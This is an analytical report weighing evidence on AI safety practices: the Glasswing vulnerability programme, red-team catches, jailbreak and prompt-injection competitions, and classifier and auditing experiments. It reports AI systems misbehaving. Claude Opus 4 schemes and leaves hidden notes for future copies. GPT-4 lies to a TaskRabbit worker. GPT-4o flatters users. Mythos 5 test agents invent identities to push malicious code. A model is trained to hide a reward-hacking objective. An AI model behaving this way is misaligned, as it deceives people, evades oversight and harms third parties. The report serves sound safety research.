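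Anthropic's count of 629 fixed flaws is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. KIberblick attributes the difference to counting rules. VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have since published a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

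The higher number measures repair better, but it is still only about 12% of the flaws reported. The share was about 6% on 22 May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 fixes for 1,596 reports.

Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the duplicates show that Anthropic had counted some flaws more than once. VulnCheck's researcher, Patrick Garrity, also pointed to the increase, but he took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

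Maintainers, many of them volunteers, did not have time to keep up with the reports. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. According to KIberblick, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours that month checking five "confirmed" findings and ended up with one minor flaw. VulnCheck counted 34 later reports that curl published, of which the project had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. More reports can therefore make the "reported" step look better while using up time that maintainers need for the next step.

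Repairs went faster where the organisation searching for flaws could also fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, though Anthropic did not say how many Cloudflare had fixed.

### When other models caught up

OpenAI had a comparable model within eleven weeks. By 23 June its GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But attackers could not download it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both required organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

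Downloadable models took longer. In June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could run on their own computers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

Z.ai announced a much stronger successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and delayed its public release for two weeks of safety testing. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI's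 separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable model available for download.

The head start over people who depend on downloadable models was therefore a little under five months. Mozilla had made its 271 repairs well before that period ended, but open-source projects had done much less. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 entries marked as fixed in early September, when Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 findings. This count probably misses some repairs, as the later figure of 217 did, but most reported flaws were evidently still unfixed when GLM-5.3 arrived.

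How much credit the restriction deserves also depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public can be judged against releasing it to everyone in April, when attackers would have had the model at once, along with any defenders who wanted it. The decision to share it with defenders can be judged against Anthropic keeping the model to itself until its safeguards were ready. In that case attackers would have been no better off, but partners would have lost at least nine weeks of searching.

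### Would other tools have found the same flaws?

Early access helped defenders less if they could have found the same flaws with tools they already had, and some could. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a month before the Mythos announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. It had also found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in other open-source software. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found at least one of the flaws Anthropic reported, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

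Companies also used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model without Mythos Preview's restrictions, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many fixes as the open-source ledger had recorded by November. Anthropic attributes the speed to the companies repairing their own code.

Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that Mythos Preview added something. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with the new model's help, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It had presumably already fixed some of the easier flaws after the earlier search, which makes the increase more impressive. But Anthropic did not say how much computing or staff time went into each search, and a longer search with the older model might have closed part of the gap. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access, described at the start, also suggests that access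 increased the number of flaws disclosed.

In November Anthropic reported that different searchers were increasingly finding the same flaws. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would usually give developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before making it public. Anthropic no longer believed that a flaw would stay private for three months. If Anthropic was right, early repairs were more urgent because attackers might soon find the same flaws, but some defenders would also have found them eventually without Glasswing.

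The ledger could help settle how much later defenders would have found the flaws without Mythos Preview. Each entry Anthropic publishes identifies the version of the code in which the model found the flaw. Researchers could run the public models of April 2026 on those versions, with equal computing budgets, and count how many of the flaws they find. A low count would support the claim that defenders needed Mythos Preview. If the count were high, Anthropic could still argue more narrowly that withholding the model denied attackers a better tool for writing exploits.

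### Did attacks fall?

The French technology site Clubic reported that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

At a stable share of 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000. A stable share would therefore not necessarily mean success, even though attackers had much better tools by the end of the year. If AI had only been uncovering flaws that attackers never used, the larger total would have pushed the share down.

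This does not show that Glasswing failed, because the number might have risen further without it. It also does not show that attacks doubled, because attackers can use a single flaw any number of times. Epoch AI, a research group that examined the records of 21 large organisations, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise in recorded flaws, but perhaps not all of it.

Exploitation was rarer among the flaws that Anthropic helped to find. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly recorded flaws that it could attribute to the company and found that attackers had exploited two. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. Garrity thinks the number is low because the flaws were of little use to attackers. Early repairs could also explain it, as could the short time that attackers have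 had to exploit recently published flaws. A better test would compare these flaws with others of similar severity, in similar software, that had been public for the same length of time.

There is little evidence about what attackers did with GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the model for download, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Victims often cannot tell which tools an attacker used, so the lack of attributions is weak evidence that no such attacks occurred. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, mentions major cyberattacks and outages in the United States and elsewhere that autumn, but does not say what caused them or whether AI played a part.

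### Publicity or caution

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Garrity was surprised by how little evidence came with the launch, and in April VulnCheck could find only one publicly recorded flaw explicitly credited to Glasswing. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertised its products in its November critique, so it has a commercial interest too.

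Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took the opposite view on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, judged that AISI's tests at least partly supported the restriction, because the model could attack weakly protected networks on its own. The maintainers' difficulties also support caution. If a limited programme sent them more reports than they could handle, an immediate public release would probably have sent even more, with less checking.

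Part of the disagreement comes from treating finding flaws and exploiting them as one ability. Schneier was writing about finding flaws, and Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of them. Anthropic claimed a clearer lead for Mythos Preview in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in writing exploits. AISI's results support the claim that the model was unusually good at carrying out attacks. They make it hard to dismiss the danger as a publicity stunt, although Anthropic may also have welcomed the attention.

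Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy by posting a hash for each unpublished flaw in its ledger. A hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's full description. Changing one word of the description would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it has not altered the text. The hashes make it difficult to invent findings afterwards, but they do not show that a flaw is serious, and the discovery dates still come from Anthropic's own records.

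According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai, which had a commercial reason to criticise the restriction, argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies. Yet it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, which suggests that it saw some value in a head start. Wider access to Mythos Preview would have helped small teams that could repair their own software, but it would have done less for volunteers who already had more reports than they could handle.

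## Case reports: flaws caught by red teams, and flaws they missed

Red teams look for flaws in AI systems by deliberately making them misbehave. A red-team catch is a flaw that a red team finds this way and reports for repair. Project Glasswing, by contrast, used an AI model to look for flaws in ordinary software.

A flaw caught by a red team makes an appealing success story because the flaw demonstrably existed, while the danger that worried the biologists at Asilomar apparently didn't. But catching a flaw prevents harm only if somebody would have exploited it, nobody else would have found and fixed it in time, and the fix works. Published accounts usually describe the discovery at length and give much less evidence on these points.

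### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

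CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. Its team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* retells the story slightly differently, attributing the mistaken first judgement to OpenAI's engineers instead of CAISI's testers. This change makes the story a neater example of outsiders seeing what the company could not.

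OpenAI's own testing had missed the flaws, and CAISI needed experts in both conventional software security and AI to exploit them, so an ordinary user would probably not have stumbled on the attack. A determined attacker might have found it, since CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws and other people had access to the same tool. The product had already been released, so CAISI's report shortened users' exposure but could not prevent it. OpenAI does not mention any real attack that used the flaws, or any search of past sessions for one.

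The company's account also gives no results from a retest. A single failed attempt would not have proved much, because an attack that still works half the time could easily fail once. Five failures in a row would be more convincing, since such an attack would produce them only about 3% of the time. Even then, the testers would have shown only that OpenAI had blocked this attack, and would still need to try variations on it.

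### Safeguards against biological misuse

The UK's AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, and from May 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to cause biological harm. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. They made more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws they found let harmful material through without triggering moderation. In response, OpenAI changed its product settings, its policy enforcement, and the training of the classifiers that flag dangerous content.

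OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policies. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of this help. The help made the testers better at finding flaws, but we can be less certain that anyone else would have found them. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the flaws would have been much harder for malicious users to discover.

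The evidence that these repairs worked is stronger than the evidence for the repairs to ChatGPT Agent's two flaws, because the testing went in rounds, with AISI attacking again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many moderation warnings while developing one. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker who set off that many warnings and eventually banned the account. The added difficulty is a proxy outcome, and no one has measured how many attackers it discouraged.

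Other testers might have found some of the same flaws. OpenAI also ran three testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours, but did not publish how many of the flaws AISI found also turned up in those campaigns.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses that US and UK government testers found in the company's classifiers, some before deployment and some after. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. A redesign aimed at the underlying weakness should hold up better against new variations, though it can also introduce new flaws.

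Nearly everything public about these catches comes from the two companies, which had reason to present them as successes. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had in-depth access, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The arrangement is also voluntary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI would receive a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only after its release. Anthropic could not repair any flaws AISI found in that model until after launch.

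### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo focused on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers or users do not want. It concluded that Anthropic should not deploy this version "either internally or externally" because the model schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful. Anthropic included that conclusion in Claude Opus 4's system card.

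In Apollo's tests, the early version tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo added that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quoted Apollo's description of the attempts but left out the end of the sentence, where Apollo said they would probably not have worked.

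Anthropic had already seen most of this behaviour in its own tests. It attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, which sets up a model for a task. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts telling the model to pursue a goal above all else. Anthropic had accidentally left a dataset relevant to this problem out of training, so it restored the data, made other changes, and judged that it had largely solved the problem. Apollo's work therefore gave outsiders independent confirmation of a flaw that Anthropic would have found anyway.

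When Anthropic released the model in May, it had not run Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on similar tests of its own, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange to receive such advice and not hire Apollo again for the final evaluation. The commenter praised the system card overall and was much harsher about companies that neither admit the risks nor try to reduce them.

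Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (June 2025) compares the early and released versions of the model across seven tasks. When the testers gave the model a goal without stressing its importance, or gave it no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. When they told it that nothing but the goal mattered, the rate did not change significantly. The released version still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Anthropic's repair therefore partly worked, in the cases where the model was under less pressure to misbehave.

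Apollo Research's advice against release concerned a version of the model that Anthropic went on to change, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic ignored the advice and released the model anyway. Anthropic already knew about the problem, so the repair can't be credited to Apollo's warning either. In June, Apollo was still unsure whether its advice had been appropriate or too cautious. It had not known what safeguards Anthropic planned to use, and found it hard to predict from artificial tests how the model would behave in real use. It wrote that it should have recommended investigating the cause and doing more safety training before deployment.

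This is one of many such assessments. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has 16 entries for models or pairs of models between August 2024 and July 2026, and in several Apollo reports no evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models posed. Any estimate of how often these assessments find problems has to include those results. They may also become harder to interpret, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo found in May 2026 that Muse Spark, a model from Meta, recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In February Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

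### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The most famous red-team story comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In the usual version, the model could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and claimed to be visually impaired when the worker asked whether it was a robot. Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) described this as what GPT-4 would do if it could not solve a CAPTCHA "but wanted to get into the website". Vice's *GPT4 hired unwitting TaskRabbit worker* called the experiment a significant case study in the risks of AI, but noted that OpenAI had published only a broad outline of it.

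ARC Evals, which ran the test, later published a detailed record, *The TaskRabbit example*, because the episode had attracted more attention than the group expected. The table compares the usual story with that record.

| Event | Usual version | Test record |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a person | GPT-4 thought of it when it met a CAPTCHA | The instructions told GPT-4 to hire someone and gave it a TaskRabbit account and a debit card with $250 |
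| Using the website | GPT-4 did it alone | A researcher typed and clicked as GPT-4 directed, then gave it the contents of each page as text |
| Asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | GPT-4 thought of it | GPT-4 proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself, and a researcher replaced this with a hint about the worker |
| Claiming to be visually impaired | GPT-4 thought of it | GPT-4 thought of it |
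| Getting past the CAPTCHA | It worked | The worker sent the answer, but the CAPTCHA had timed out |

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell corrected the usual version of the story. According to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a newsletter article that draws on her analysis, the model had a great deal of human help. It was told to have a worker open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and the worker did so without asking whether the customer was human. That question came later, when the model needed help logging in to the new account.

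The newsletter makes its own mistake in stating that ARC's staff directed the model to log in. According to the test record, GPT-4 decided on its own to check that the account worked. The researcher stepped in only after a CAPTCHA blocked the login, and the researcher's hint did not suggest lying. GPT-4 then wrote, in the reasoning it produced before each action, that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

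The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person to complete a task without anyone telling it to, but poor evidence that it could have planned and carried out the whole scheme alone, which is the frightening part of the usual version. ARC Evals let researchers help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. In later work it stopped helping models when they got stuck.

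The testers showed that GPT-4 could invent an excuse, and knowing this can help in judging risk. But the episode does not show that testing prevented any harm. The test record describes no repair, and people using GPT-4 would soon have discovered the capability themselves.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, nevertheless lists the test as an incident, with OpenAI and the worker as the parties allegedly harmed. Counting tests as incidents could mislead anyone who uses incident counts to judge whether safety practices work, because a company that tests more can appear to cause more harm.

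### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025, even though its testers had noticed something wrong with it. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

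OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the company thinks the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups, seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the positive results from the automated tests and the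 A/B test.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. OpenAI also concluded that its decision was wrong, and promised to block future launches over problems of this kind even when the metrics were good.

To evaluate that policy, we would need to know how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. The testers' judgement would look very valuable if only this update had made them uneasy, but if some of them had doubts about every update, the policy would have blocked all of the updates.

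Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI saw from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This repair was unusually reliable because OpenAI already knew how the previous version behaved. But users found the flaw by being exposed to it, and OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice.

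### Tests that reached real people

Testing can itself put people at risk. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents, using seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

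In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only inside a secure environment built for such material. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

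AISI caught dangerous behaviour in the models and published it, but it missed flaws in its own safeguards, which failed to keep the test away from the public. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and had not reconsidered quickly enough whether open internet access was still acceptable for more capable models.

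Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That is about one in five Mythos 5 runs, but it is hard to treat this as a reliable rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in some runs without this error. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real.

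Other testers would probably have discovered the behaviour before long. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that both companies had seen similar behaviour in their own tests within about a month. In one case at Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models, a model mistakenly given internet access broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. AISI has since begun introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring. A good test of these repairs would be to have agents attempt forbidden connections to dummy targets and count how many get through.

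### Six exercises and a public competition

Individual cases cannot show how often red-teaming works. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviews 104 research papers and six exercises that companies or event organisers had made public. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a group of models tested at the hacker conference DEF CON.

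Testers found harmful behaviour in all six, including problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is good evidence that red-teaming adds something to other tests. But if a red team finds problems in every model, finding some in a particular model is little help in judging whether that model is safe enough to release.

None of the six exercises led the developer to withhold its model. The developers may have fixed the problems well enough, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell, because companies gave few details of their fixes and had no common standard for reporting them. Feffer and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest that may make a company's own testers reluctant to recommend stopping a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to stop it. The six exercises are not a representative sample, because a company that abandoned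 a model after testing might never have announced either the model or the test.

Where testers looked also affected what they found. Crowdworkers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to a kind of harm that was easy to produce. Experts had much longer, and two of their exercises lasted six or seven months. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language, while 19 dealt only with harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as revealing private information. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* concludes that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", but recommends using it alongside other tests.

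A public competition in late 2025 produced figures for comparing models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Competitors planted instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

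Participants succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low rate still matters if attackers can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

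These rates do not measure danger in ordinary use. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas real attackers would often have to guess. But many attempts came from people with little experience, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants were still succeeding steadily at the end. They may not still have been finding new flaws, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a reworded attack could count as another success. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks had together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

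The organisers also tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Many other developers can therefore learn of flaws in their own models if they hear about attacks that beat a well-defended one.

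Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition because security tests quickly go out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers had held further rounds up to August 2026. If they reran some old attacks alongside new ones in each round, they could check whether earlier repairs still held.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Reports of the flaws testers caught leave out the ones they missed. Two teams working separately can estimate how many flaws were missed, using a method ecologists developed to count animals. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

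The following numbers are invented. One red team finds 12 flaws in a model and another finds 10, of which 4 are the same. The second team has therefore found 4 of the first team's 12, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so the estimate is that 12 remain undiscovered.

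For this calculation to work, both teams must test the same version of the model, and the developer must not repair the first team's findings before the second has finished. The teams must not share hints, and someone has to decide consistently when two reports describe the same flaw. The calculation also assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team found as one it missed. This assumption usually fails when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones.

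Suppose the model really has 5 easy flaws and 80 hard ones. Each team finds 80% of the easy flaws. The first team finds 10% of the hard ones and the second finds 7.5%. If the teams work independently, their average results would be:

| Kind of flaw | Actual number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Hard | 80 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 85 | 12 | 10 | 3.8 |

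The results look almost the same as before, and the formula again gives an estimate of about 30 flaws, but the model has 85. Because the teams found the same easy flaws, they appear to have found a much larger share of the total than they did. Feffer and colleagues found that hurried testers return to easy kinds of harm, which suggests that this error would be common in practice. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

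The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide the work between them or the developer repairs the first team's findings too early, because the teams will then find few of the same flaws. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. With 3 shared flaws instead of 4, the estimated total would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24.

Companies could already collect the figures needed to estimate how many flaws their red teams missed. AISI ran one of four campaigns that tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, and both AISI and CAISI examined Anthropic's classifiers. A developer could give two such teams the same version, keep them apart, and publish how many flaws each found and how many both found, without describing any of them. Choosing teams with different skills, or having both search the same difficult areas thoroughly, would make them less likely to share only the easy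 flaws. Even a rough minimum for the number of missed flaws would help a developer decide whether to release a model after repairing the known ones or keep looking.

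## Controlled experiments: safeguards switched on and off

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the claim, sometimes made by sceptics, that belief in AI safety practices rests only on stories. Researchers can copy an AI model exactly, add a safeguard to one copy and give both copies the same tasks. They can then compare what happens with and without the intervention, which nobody could do for the moratorium of 1974 or the staged release of GPT-2.

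### Filters around a model

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that check what users send to a model and what the model writes back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company makes them. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's message, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

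The cleanest comparison tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, using techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training. About 86% succeeded when the model had only its ordinary safety training, and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers on. The researchers had already discarded attempts that failed even on a model with no safety training, so the 86% figure does not apply to attacks in general.

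In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with real users, the safeguards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and running the system took 23.7% more computing. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

In a better-known test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a different version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

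That version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. A model that refused everything would have passed the same test. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested one system, and the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on another, so quoting them together makes the safeguard look better than either experiment showed. Sharma and colleagues also built an improved version for the wider range of weapons, which wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, but the participants never attacked it directly.

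Participants attacked only protected models, so the contest had no control group. The researchers therefore replayed a tenth of the participants' messages on several versions of the model. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time with no safety training and 14% with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were probably so low because participants had changed their questions to get them past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training let through 14% of these attacks but 86% of another set, so an attack success rate means little without a description of the attacks.

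### Cheaper filters, and perhaps better ones

In later tests, Anthropic found attacks that got past this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors, all of which judge each answer together with the question that prompted it. The final version checks the model's internal activity in every conversation, which takes very little compute, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

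Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Testers' messages | Flaws per million messages | Added computing (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
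| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in computing compares the final version with the version in the table that used the most. Compared with the earlier design, the reduction is still nearly 30-fold. The final version refused about one query in 2,000 in a month-long trial on real traffic.

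The improvement in safety is less certain because testers found so few flaws. At the earlier design's rate, testers sending 198,000 messages would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments during the series.

The paid contests did not always attract the strongest attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak, one that drew out answers to all eight questions in similar detail to an unprotected model's, for the version that used a small classifier first. Expert testers outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding one, which is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard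 to find but does not show that none exist.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how attacks that evade a filter affect the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly. Under two kinds of attack that had worked on the earlier design, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and still receive poor advice, which a count of successful attacks would miss. The difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's abilities less.

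### Audits with a known answer

Filters are meant to stop people from misusing a model, while audits look for harmful tendencies in the model itself. In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers and to hide this objective. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but a fourth team without that access did not.

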